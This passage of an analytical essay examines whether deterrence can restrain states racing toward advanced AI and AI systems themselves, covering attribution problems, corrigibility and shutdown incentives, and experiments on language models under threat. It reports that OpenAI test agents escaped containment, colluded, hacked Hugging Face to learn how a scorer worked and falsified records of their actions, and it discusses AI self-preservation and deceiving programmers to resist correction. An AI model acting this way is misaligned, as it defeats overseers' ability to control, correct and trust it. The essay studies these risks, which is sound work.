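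The trigger for an alert is still unclear. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that it might include an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold. In a speech on November 10, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments set the next session for November 27, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

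Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved, and that competition over AI would continue as before. Four days before he spoke, Washington had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement on human involvement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

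None of this amounts to MAIM. The announced terms set no limit on AI development and provide for no inspections. The channel could still make a standoff less dangerous. If an American AI system attacked Chinese computers by accident, a quick explanation might stop Beijing from mistaking the attack for an act of war. But Beijing would not learn through the channel how close an American project was to superintelligence, which a government would need to know before deciding to sabotage such a project.

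The United States has also offered some assurance. On December 1 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the country was not pursuing the "strangulation of China" or regime change there, but that it insisted on a favorable balance of power in the region, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Chinese leaders may well believe him about present policy, but Delaney worries about what a later American government would do if superintelligence meant it no longer had to bargain.

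## When the attacker cannot be identified

A country can retaliate only if it knows whom to hit. Nuclear planners seldom worried about this, because a missile's flight path leads back to its launch site. Computer attacks are generally harder to trace. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) opens with a 2010 remark by William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defense, that a missile comes with a return address but a computer virus generally does not. In the early 2000s, hackers copied Army helicopter specifications and Air Force flight-planning software from American military networks. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* says the United States did not retaliate because it was difficult to identify the attacker.

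An escaped AI system could be harder to trace than a hacker. It might run on rented or hijacked computers in several countries at once, and no government or gang would have ordered what it did.

### What anonymity does to the threat

The earlier sections treated *r*, the chance that the other side carries out its threat, as a single number. When an attacker may stay hidden, it helps to split that number in two:

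*r = a·w*

Here *a* is the chance that the victim correctly identifies the attacker, and *w* is the chance that it is then willing to respond. With the base numbers (*G* = 100, *s* = 0.6, *L* = 200, *N* = 0), *w* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.5, an attacker expects to gain 60 and lose 90, so it still refrains. It breaks even when *a* is one in three, because the expected loss is then also 60. Below that, the attacker expects a net gain, even though the victim has the weapons to respond and is almost certainly willing to use them.

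Baliga and colleagues cite Lindsay's *Tipping the Scales*, among others, for this discounting of the penalty. The discount is probably smaller for serious attacks. A country that has lost its power grid will spend far more on finding the culprit than one that has lost some email, and attackers have more chances to leave a trace in a complicated operation. Attackers might therefore get away with many small thefts and still be afraid to try anything catastrophic.

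Deterrence by denial does not depend on identifying the attacker, as Hendrycks and Khoja argued for MAIM. Joseph Nye's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* adds two other restraints that poor attribution does not badly weaken: economic ties that make an attack harm the attacker too, and shared taboos. Both assume the attacker has some stake in the existing order.

### A model of uncertain blame

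Multiplying *a* by *w* leaves out what happens when the victim blames the wrong party. Baliga and colleagues include this in a game between one defender and several potential attackers. Chance may give one of them an opportunity to strike, and he decides whether to take it. The defender cannot see his decision, only a signal that stands for all her evidence, such as the choice of target, the location of the servers and the style of the code. One possible signal is that nothing unusual has happened. She then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

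The defender gains from hitting the guilty party and loses from hitting an innocent one, so her best policy is to retaliate only when she is sure enough of her target. If retaliation is worth 0.4 to her and she loses 1 by hitting an innocent party, she should retaliate only when she is more than 60 percent sure. The attackers don't know exactly what retaliation is worth to her, so they can only estimate her threshold.

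Her evidence can mislead her in three ways, and the paper gives a real case of each:

- **A missed attack.** While the Stuxnet worm was wrecking Iran's centrifuges, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic saboteurs.
- **A false alarm.** In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be after its voter database. The hackers were working for the Michigan Democratic Party, which had hired them to simulate a Russian attack.
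- **The wrong culprit.** In 1998 the Pentagon attributed an intrusion into its networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the traffic seemed to come from. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

Missed attacks weaken deterrence in an obvious way, because the attacker goes unpunished. False accusations weaken it too. What deters an attacker is the difference between his chance of punishment if he attacks and his chance of punishment if he does not. If *f* is the chance that he suffers retaliation after doing nothing, he attacks when

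*s·G > (r − f)·L*

Suppose attribution works 60 percent of the time, so that *r* is 0.54. Attacking is then worth 60 − 108, or −48, and the attacker holds back. But if a defender prone to false alarms would retaliate against him 30 percent of the time when nobody had attacked, holding back is worth −60, and attacking becomes the better choice. The threat then fails because holding back does not assure him of being spared. If false alarms are frequent, the defender also learns to doubt her evidence, so she retaliates less often when the attack is real.

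In the model, one attacker's aggression encourages the others. Suppose two suspects, A and B, attack equally often, and a clue is twice as likely to appear if A is guilty as it is if B is guilty. A defender who finds the clue is about 67 percent sure it was A. She retaliates because her threshold is 60 percent. If B starts attacking twice as often, the same clue leaves her only 50 percent sure it was A, and she does nothing. A is now less likely to face retaliation, so A attacks more. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea made a good cover because it already had a reputation for such attacks.

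This encouragement does not keep raising the rate of attack indefinitely, because if every attacker doubled his rate, each would be at least as suspect as before and would face at least as much retaliation.

Better evidence about who attacked usually helps the defender, but not always. Suppose that, in the original case, a further round of forensics would leave her 90 percent sure of A's guilt half the time and 43 percent sure the other half. She would then retaliate only when she was 90 percent sure, rather than whenever she found the clue, and about a third of A's attacks that leave the clue would go unpunished. Baliga and colleagues warn for this sort of reason against pursuing too much certainty, and against detecting more attacks of a kind that nobody can trace.

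The cases illustrate the model but don't measure how strong these effects are. The model also assumes that the defender knows who the possible attackers are. If she has never considered that an AI system might be acting alone, she will suspect someone else.

### Tracing a terrorist's bomb

Nuclear strategists faced a similar problem in the fear that a government might secretly give terrorists a bomb and escape blame. Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, accept the logic of this fear but doubt that the culprits could stay anonymous. *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a Belfer Center policy brief, reports that investigators traced 73 percent of past high-casualty terrorist attacks. Lieber and Press put the share at 97 percent for attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on a major ally's territory. With a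 will of 0.9, these figures give an *r* of about 0.66 and 0.87, far above the 0.3 below which an attack becomes worthwhile.

Those rates are for identifying the group, but retaliating against a government also requires identifying the group's sponsor. Lieber and Press think this would be easy because few countries sponsor terrorism, few groups have more than one sponsor, and only one sponsor, Pakistan, had nuclear weapons or enough material to make them.

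They also doubt that a victim would wait for proof. In their example, quoted in the Wilson Quarterly, Israel suspects Iran of supplying the weapons for a Hezbollah bombing. They find it hard to imagine Israeli leaders holding back because of lingering doubts. They are probably right, but a victim that retaliates on suspicion also raises *f*.

*Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) supports building the best possible attribution capabilities but finds their value as a deterrent uncertain. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) points out that the danger of nuclear terrorism extends beyond deliberate transfers.

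The argument from a short list of suspects applies for now to attacks that require the most capable AI models, because only a few companies can build them. The list will grow as other developers catch up, and it is already long for any attack that a freely downloadable model could carry out.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and the company did not know whose agents they were. On July 16 it announced that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI system had run the attack from start to finish. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but still did not know which model had carried them out. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

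The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of their safeguards for the test and meant to keep them cut off from the internet, but they got out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it give the sequence:

- **July 11 to 13:** The agents break into Hugging Face.
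- **July 16:** Hugging Face announces the intrusion.
- **July 17:** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the intruder has touched OpenAI's data.
- **July 19:** A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents.
- **July 20:** The two companies compare evidence and find that it matches.
- **July 21:** OpenAI announces that its models were responsible.

OpenAI thus took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it with its own agents, and for part of that time it was asking the victim for information. It had also missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop.

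The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI first said the models wanted secret information to cheat on the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, and described a stranger motive in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to be working alone, had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed the automated scorer would also check how they had found them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

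METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read very long transcripts, though it describes those tools as often unreliable. Its account of the motive is the best available but may not be final.

Asking who stood to gain, as detectives often do, would not have helped here, because no rival, thief or government benefited. METR also found that agents had researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined contained small falsifications. The agents did this to fool the scorer, but a system that wanted to hide from investigators could do the same.

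Attribution succeeded because OpenAI recognized the agents as its own and admitted it. Hugging Face had found useful evidence, including the name of an OpenAI server, and the two companies were on good enough terms to share what they knew within a day. A Chinese company whose agents had broken into a Pentagon contractor might take longer to come forward, and the contractor might not believe its explanation.

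### An AI system that draws two states into war

In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda (2026) considers what an attack of unknown origin could do between nuclear powers. A catalytic nuclear war is one that a third party deliberately sets off, or makes worse, because it expects to gain. Earlier writers usually assumed that the third party would be a small nuclear power, an ally or a terrorist group. Panda adds AI systems that earn enough money to pay for their own computing, and so keep running without human help. Such a system would not need access to anyone's nuclear weapons, and war would not have to be its goal.

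Suppose two nuclear-armed rivals are both moving to regulate the computers an AI system depends on. The system might attack one and leave evidence pointing to the other, because a crisis between them would distract both. In another of Panda's scenarios, an AI system poses online as an independent expert on one country's missiles and builds a record of accurate claims. During a crisis, it publishes false evidence that the country has moved warheads forward. The rival's analysts trust the source, and the rival raises its forces' readiness.

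Panda claims only that self-sustaining systems are probably getting closer, and some of his scenarios require them to be very capable. He concedes that the false expert works only if the rival's analysts lack AI tools good enough to catch it. His simplest scenario is more troubling because the system needs no plan to start a war. A country detects the system during a crisis, suspects that its adversary controls it, and could go to war out of fear.

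The model of uncertain blame helps explain how this could happen. Suppose a country starts out believing that its adversary is ten times more likely to attack than an AI acting alone, and then finds evidence that fits an AI acting alone three times better than it fits the adversary. The country will still be about 77 percent sure that the adversary is guilty. More evidence could correct the mistake if there were time to gather it. The Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days, and OpenAI took nine days to recognize its own agents, in peacetime and with full access to its own records.

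A false report can set military forces in motion even when people are in charge. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report that an American military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence assessment in spring 2026. The assessment wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Intercepting it would not necessarily have led to war, let alone nuclear war, but the error occurred without anyone even trying to deceive the analyst.

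### Holding developers and states answerable

One reply is that a deterrer can threaten the AI system's developer, or the government of the country where it runs, instead of the system itself. President Kennedy did something similar in October 1962, when he announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack, whoever gave the order. Lieber and Press's argument works in the same way, because a government that expects to be held responsible for a terrorist's bomb has a strong reason not to supply one.

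Several critics think OpenAI should answer for its agents. Hannes Cools, a social scientist quoted by The Korea Times, points out that people decided to switch off the safeguards. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who focus on what the models did and neglect what managers decided may end up building the company's defense for it. They list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. In November, Farrell (2026) also reported a lawsuit against OpenAI in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*.

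The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that OpenAI would be liable if an employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, even if it had hired and trained that employee carefully. But an AI system is neither an employee nor a legal person, so a plaintiff has to show that OpenAI itself was negligent. That is hard to prove because nobody has settled what reasonable care means for such a model, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Weil wants developers to be liable even without negligence, as keepers of wild animals are.

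Governments are harder to hold responsible than companies. Finlay and Payne note in *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks* that international law makes a state responsible only for unlawful acts attributable to it, which may not include the actions of a private company's runaway model. Some proposals would hold governments responsible for any cyberattack from their territory, whoever carried it out. The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* explains that this is less clear-cut than it sounds, because nuclear retaliation is very unlikely to hit the wrong country, but a state retaliating for a cyberattack cannot be as confident. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender does better by committing to a policy in advance, but that the policy should sometimes call for a milder response when an attack's origin is especially unclear.

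### Accidents and stolen models

Nobody at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face, so there was no such choice for a threat to deter. A threat could still have affected how carefully the company ran its tests. Suppose that a developer can save 5 by skimping on containment, which raises the chance of a harmful escape from 1 percent to 6 percent. If the developer would lose 200 for each escape traced to it, and every escape is traced, skimping adds 10 to its expected loss, so containment is worth the money. If fewer than half of escapes are traced, skimping saves more than it adds to the expected loss. The threat is also weaker for a catastrophe, because a company cannot lose more than it has.

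Heavier penalties could make attribution harder by giving developers a reason to hide escapes. OpenAI came forward, invited outside investigators and published what it had found. METR admits that when drafting its report, it considered the risk of discouraging developers from doing this again. If doubling the loss from 200 to 400 made developers so secretive that the chance of tracing an escape fell from 0.9 to 0.4, the expected loss would drop from 180 to 160. The problem is more serious between states, because a government that expected a military response to an accident would have a strong reason to hide it.

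Theft makes the attacker harder to identify. Michael Levi, in a report on nuclear terrorism for the Council on Foreign Relations, looked for ways to discourage governments from giving weapons to terrorists or losing them through poor security. The same approach would give AI developers and their governments a reason to guard their models. But tracing a weapon or a model to its source does not show who used it. If criminals steal an American model and use it to attack a Chinese bank, even identifying the model with certainty would point investigators to the wrong culprit.

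Punishing an AI model's country of origin regardless of who used the model would give others a reason to frame that country. Baliga and colleagues find that attackers prefer to imitate rivals who are already aggressive, or whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute. A model stolen from a well-known laboratory would make a good disguise, and the third party in Panda's scenarios could use one to turn two governments against each other. The rule is even harder to apply to models that anyone can download. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack against it, the company could not tell whether the attacker was using one of these or a commercial model whose safeguards had been bypassed.

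Holding developers accountable therefore makes the most sense before anything goes wrong, when they can still improve their security or delay a test. Once a system has escaped, punishing its developer gives the system no reason to stop, unless it cares what happens to the developer.

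## What an AI system has to lose

To deter an AI system itself, people would have to threaten something that the system values and that they can reach. Nuclear weapons did this effectively to states. The political scientist John Herz observed in 1957 that air power and nuclear weapons had dissolved the hard shell that once protected a country's interior. From then on, each nuclear power stood to lose its cities and population if it attacked. A misaligned AI has no territory, population or industry to lose, and no voters to punish it for a disaster.

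This objection is about *L* in the inequality. With the usual figures (an expected gain *s·G* of 60, *r* at 0.9 and *N* at 0), a threat deters only if *L* is more than about 67. In the nuclear example, *L* was 200, well above that. If *L* is close to zero, even a threat that people are certain to carry out will not deter.

The usual answer is that people can turn the system off. Whether that counts as a loss depends on what the system wants, an awkward word for software. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, borrow a test from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A driver who intends to hit a pedestrian keeps watching and steers to make the collision more likely, whereas a driver who merely foresees a collision does not. By the same test, an AI system wants an outcome, whether or not it feels anything, if it monitors its surroundings and adjusts its behavior to make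 that outcome more likely.

### Shutdown and deletion

An AI system has something to lose from shutdown if one of its goals is to keep running, or if it has a goal it can achieve only by running. Many systems may have neither kind of goal. Developers often run one model as many separate instances, each of which handles a single task and then stops. An instance whose only goal is to finish its task loses nothing if people shut it down once the task is done.

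Copies weaken the threat even against a system with long-term aims. Suppose a system's future work is worth 200 to it and ten copies share the work equally. Switching off one copy removes at most 20 of that value, and less if the other nine can take over its work. With *r* at 0.9, people would have to threaten four of the ten copies, for a loss of 80, for the threat to outweigh an expected gain of 60. A copy that cared only about its own survival would be easier to deter, because the survival of the other nine would be worth nothing to it.

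Deletion means erasing the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, so that nobody can start it again. For a system that expects people to restart it after a shutdown, deletion is the greater loss, but people would have to erase every copy, including stolen ones. Deletion also matters less to a system if a successor has the same aims. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives an extreme case, in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goals may decide to destroy itself so that the stronger one can take control.

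### Retraining

Retraining would leave the system running but change its goals. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that keeping its goals may matter more to a software agent than surviving. People usually value staying alive for its own sake, but a program that can duplicate itself has less reason to preserve any one copy. If every copy came to pursue something else, however, nothing would be left working toward its present goal. By the system's own standards, retraining could even be worse than deletion, because the retrained system might work against its original goal.

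The threat works only on a system that cares about what happens after the change, and an unchanged copy elsewhere would weaken the threat. The system also has to believe that it can avoid the change by behaving well. AI companies routinely retrain and replace models that have done nothing wrong, which weakens the threat just as false accusations do. If a system expects a 90 percent chance of retraining after misbehaving and a 50 percent chance after behaving well, misbehaving adds only 40 percentage points to the risk, so *L* has to exceed 150 to outweigh a gain of 60.

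A threat of retraining can also encourage concealment. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers a system that learns its programmers meant it to have a different goal. By default, the system has a reason to stop them from correcting the mistake, and it might do so by deceiving them about its goal.

### Computing power and the goal itself

Taking away computing power would hurt any system that could achieve more of its goals with more of it, and people could take it away gradually. Having many copies offers little protection if they all rely on the same supply. The threat is weaker against a system that has found computers its developer does not control, and it would not deter an instance that will never need more computing power than it has. The LessWrong Wiki also mentions a possible AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, which would lose nothing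 from a cut.

The most general threat is to defeat the system's goal directly. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. It might accept deletion if a successor took over the count, but a successor would not help if someone threatened to keep adding sand to the beach. Even an instance that is about to stop running has something to lose if it cares about what happens afterwards.

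To use this threat, a deterrer would need to know the system's goal and be able to thwart it. The goal might be very narrow. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been preoccupied with how a test would be scored, so canceling the test might have been a bigger loss to them than deletion.

### Why almost any goal might do

All these threats depend on what a system wants. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) gives a reason to think that nearly any goal would give a system something to lose. One of his examples is a robot built to play chess. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to resist being unplugged even though nobody gave it a fear of death. For the same reason, it would try to copy itself and acquire resources. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives and expects them in any sufficiently advanced system unless something explicitly counteracts them.

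Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals are useful for so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even an agent that does not value survival for its own sake has a reason to preserve itself if it has a goal that extends into the future and that it could help achieve by surviving.

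Such drives make an AI system easier to deter, though people who worry about AI usually see them as bad news because they also lead the system to resist control. A system that needs computers for its plans has a reason to avoid losing them, and people can threaten to take the computers away without knowing what the plans are. The objection that an AI system has nothing to lose is therefore much stronger for a short-lived instance than for a system with long-term plans, which is the kind people fear most.

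However, the thesis shows only that *L* is probably above zero, and *L* has to be above 67. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* used decision theory to examine what an agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. It found a bias toward choices that leave less to chance, and another toward preserving the agent's own desires, as Bostrom had predicted. These biases mean that reasons to make such choices are common among possible agents, but a particular agent might still give up its desires for a large enough prize.

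How much a system has to lose also depends on how well it is already doing. If people restrict it so tightly that its prospects under their control are worth only 10 to it, shutdown would take away that 10 and any gains it had not yet secured. That would do little to deter it from pursuing a large prize. Ambition can make deterrence even harder. An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible would lose a factory if people shut it down, but it might gain every factory in the world by defeating them.

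Bostrom warns against relying on instrumental reasons to keep a superintelligence safe. An agent that cooperates only because cooperation serves its goal will stop when it expects to do better another way. A deterred system cooperates for this kind of reason, so people would have to keep the threat strong enough to deter it for as long as it existed.

### Systems that are indifferent to shutdown

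Some researchers would rather remove a system's reason to avoid shutdown than use it as a deterrent. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint that it is turning against people. An AI that wants to survive would first have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. This might be only slightly difficult for an extremely intelligent system.

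Suppose instead that the AI rates its own destruction as highly as a successful defection. If it decides to defect, it will probably leave the explosives alone, because a plan that ignores them is simpler and less likely to fail. The person with the detonator can then destroy it.

Soares and colleagues examine a way to build this indifference, using a correction to the system's utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes. Let *U<sub>N</sub>* be its score for normal operation and *U<sub>S</sub>* a score that rewards shutting down. If nobody presses the shutdown button, the system gets *U<sub>N</sub>*. If somebody does, it gets *U<sub>S</sub>* + *f*, where

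*f* = (expected *U<sub>N</sub>* if nobody presses the button) − (expected *U<sub>S</sub>* if somebody does)

If the system expects 100 from normal operation and 5 from shutdown, *f* is 95, so both cases are worth 100. Without this balance, a system that expects less from shutdown has a reason to stop people from pressing the button, and one that expects more has a reason to get someone to press it, perhaps by behaving alarmingly on purpose.

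The correction sets *L* for shutdown to zero. This indifference makes the system safer to switch off, but it also means that the threat of shutdown can't deter it. Soares and colleagues prove that, before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, the system acts exactly like one that maximizes *U<sub>N</sub>* and believes nobody will press it, as if *r* were zero. If an attack offered an expected gain of 60 and waiting offered nothing, the system would attack regardless of any threat to press the button.

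Other threats would remain after the correction. For instance, losing half its computers would still matter to the system as long as it expected to keep running. But any loss that a developer can threaten also gives the system a motive to resist, in this case by defending the computers.

Indifference has other flaws, which Soares and colleagues set out:

- **Successors.** An indifferent system will not accept even the slightest cost to make its creations obey the button. If it writes software for construction machinery, it may leave out the command that would bring the machines to a safe halt.
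- **Managing the news.** Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the system on heads and nothing on tails, for an average of 5. If the system builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, it expects 10, because the button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads.

Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had solved the shutdown problem, which is to design a system that obeys its shutdown button without trying to prevent or cause the button's use. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) proposes making shutdown the system's goal instead. If such an AI worked out how to escape human control, it would shut itself down rather than harm anyone. Threatening it with shutdown would be useless, because shutdown is its goal, or worse, because it might manipulate people into switching it off, as Soares and colleagues warn. Goldstein thinks this problem is less serious than they do.

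Soares and colleagues also doubt that developers can solve the problem by adding penalties, such as one for deceiving the programmers. A system that still has a reason to deceive them will search for methods that the definition of deception does not cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. Deterrence is open to the same criticism, because it leaves the motive in place and adds a penalty for acting on it. The criticism seems persuasive as advice to developers who can still choose a system's goals, but it is less helpful to people who have already got those goals wrong and can't change them.

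### Shutdown as prevention

Switching off a system during an attack stops the attack whether or not the system wants to keep running. Criminal lawyers call this incapacitation, and Abbott and Sarch distinguish it from deterrence. Imprisonment, for example, prevents a person from robbing banks even if he doesn't fear prison. But switching a system off after an attack, as punishment, helps only if the system expected it beforehand and that expectation affected its choice.

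Shutting a system down to prevent an attack is a form of denial. If people can stop nine out of ten attacks that would have succeeded, *s* falls from 0.6 to 0.06 and the expected gain falls from 60 to 6. A system with nothing to lose might still try, but it would succeed only 6 percent of the time.

Using shutdown to deter an AI system can also conflict with using it to prevent an attack. Deterrence requires telling the system about the switch, but prevention may work better if the switch is secret, because a system that knows about it can plan around it. People who say they can always pull the plug are usually describing prevention, which may work but would not make the system any less willing to attack.

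### Punishing AI in law

Legal scholars have considered whether a court could punish an AI system directly. Abbott and Sarch describe a case in which police detained one. Random Darknet Shopper, a program in an art project, received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend in an online marketplace. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and in 2015 the Swiss police took it into custody with its purchases. They later returned the program and everything it had bought except the Ecstasy.

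Hallevy (2010) proposes three models of liability in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*. A court could treat the AI as the instrument of a person who commits a crime through it. It could hold people responsible for a crime that was a natural and probable consequence of what they did with the system. Or it could convict the AI itself. Hallevy sees no reason to exempt a system that meets every requirement of an offense, and he compares AI systems to corporations, which courts can already convict.

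Abbott and Sarch take the idea of directly punishing AI seriously because some harm may have no culpable person behind it. They imagine two expert programmers who contribute separately to a self-driving car. Their contributions interact and cause the car to deliberately run into people in striped shirts. Convicting either programmer would be unfair because neither could reasonably have foreseen the interaction.

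Abbott and Sarch accept that AI, as people operated and envisioned it in 2019, would probably not respond to punishment, but argue that destroying a harmful system could still deter its developers, owners and users, who would lose the money it made. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart had made a similar argument about people. Jeremy Bentham thought punishing children and the insane was pointless because they could not be deterred, and Hart replied that punishing them might still make other people more likely to obey the law.

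*Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) points out that a sanction will deter a robot only if the robot's algorithms include it when they calculate risks and rewards. Lemley and Casey consider a "robot death penalty" for some kinds of bad behavior. But a programmer who can make a system respond to punishment can often make it obey the law directly, which Abbott and Sarch suggest may be more effective.

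Other arguments for punishing AI do not depend on deterrence. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* responds to critics of military robots, who object that there may be no appropriate person to punish for what the robots do. The essay takes seriously the idea that the robots themselves could be responsible. Abbott and Sarch discuss law professor Christina Mulligan's argument that revenge on a robot may give its victims psychological satisfaction. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) examines what remains unknown about the public's desire to punish AI. A punishment could satisfy the public without affecting what the next system does.

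Abbott and Sarch decide against punishing AI because it would require radical changes to the law and because they worry about drawbacks such as "rights creep," in which treating AI as an offender leads toward giving it rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability. Their premise that AI will not respond to punishment may not hold for newer systems that can understand a threat and account for it in their plans, but only experiments can show how those systems behave.

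### Wanting nothing and wanting something unknown

People who say that nobody can deter an AI system may mean that it wants nothing, or only that they don't know what it wants. If a program doesn't adjust its behavior toward any outcome, *L* is zero for every threat, and *G* is zero too. It could still cause a catastrophe, as the Soviet warning equipment nearly did in 1983, but it makes no decision that a threat could influence, so people can only build it better or stop it in time.

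A system with unknown aims may have a great deal to lose. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so people cannot infer from a system's intelligence what it would count as a loss. Suppose investigators think there is a one in four chance that a system depends on a particular data center. If it does, destroying the data center would mean a loss of 200 to the system, and if it doesn't, the system would lose nothing. The average loss is 50, which is below the 67 needed to deter the system, but the system knows its own aims. The threat therefore has a one in four chance of being strong enough and a three in four chance of having no effect.

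Threatening several things at once would make it more likely that the system values at least one of them. The best choices are things that most long-term goals require, such as computing power. Investigators could also watch what the system tries to protect. A system that understood this would have a reason to hide what it valued, because people could threaten anything they found out about. Secrecy would also put the system at a disadvantage, since people who did not know what it valued could not credibly promise to leave those things alone.

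## How current AI models respond to threats

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a sensible reply to a threat, but only experiments can show whether the threat changes what they do. In a good test of deterrence, researchers would tell a model that it will suffer a loss if it takes a forbidden action and that people will leave it alone otherwise. They would then vary the size and likelihood of the loss. Researchers have rarely tested models this way. More often they have threatened a model with something that would happen however it behaved, or asked it to play a person or a government under threat.

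### Threats and tips in prompts

*The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) describes a test of a social media claim that language models give better answers to users who offer them a tip. The experimenters added a line to each prompt for GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2, either promising $1, $10, $100 or $1,000 for a perfect response or saying there would be no tip. The models never received any money and had no way to spend it. If a bigger tip did improve an answer, the cause might be that the words resembled text in which people take more care.

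*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that being polite to a model sometimes made its answers more accurate and sometimes less, and that it was hard to predict which. Because tone alone can change accuracy, a threat that changed a model's accuracy on some set of questions would be weak evidence that the model had anything to lose. Accuracy is also the wrong thing to measure, because deterrence is about whether a model refrains from something it would otherwise do.

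### Penalties in simulated societies

*Law in Silico* (2025) comes closer to testing the inequality. It had language models play citizens who could commit three kinds of crime, and varied the prompt's description of punishment. Crime rose sharply when the prompt described punishment as rare, and fell as the described punishment grew from minor penalties to years in prison. When serious consequences were likely, none of the simulated citizens broke the law.

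Deterrence theory predicts this pattern, but the wording changed both the chance of punishment (*r*) and the loss (*L*). "Rarely get in trouble" describes *r*, a long prison sentence describes *L*, and "serious consequences likely" describes both. The models also committed fewer crimes when they played citizens with a clear religious affiliation. This suggests that they were reproducing what people generally believe about crime, including that punishment deters it, so their behavior in these roles may not show that the models themselves can be deterred.

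Experiments with games have given mixed results. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents with assigned strategies cooperated or defected and could punish one another. Defectors took over the population by the second round when the model decided how heavy the punishments were, but every agent switched to a cooperative strategy when the experimenters set the punishments higher.

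*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports the opposite. Human players of the same game contributed about twelve more tokens in the final round when players could punish each other, but the agents contributed between 0.25 and 2.32 fewer, depending on the size of the model. This may be partly because some models punished generous players more than stingy ones, which has the same effect as the false accusations discussed earlier. But a 32-billion-parameter model that did target stingy players got no more cooperation either. Agents that had just been punished were also no more likely to punish others in the next round, so they may hardly have been reacting to punishment.

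A limited search found no study from 2026 that varied the probability or severity of a penalty and measured whether it deterred a model. The worked examples assign values to *r* and *L* for an imaginary model, but nobody can yet do this for a real one.

### When a model learns it will be replaced

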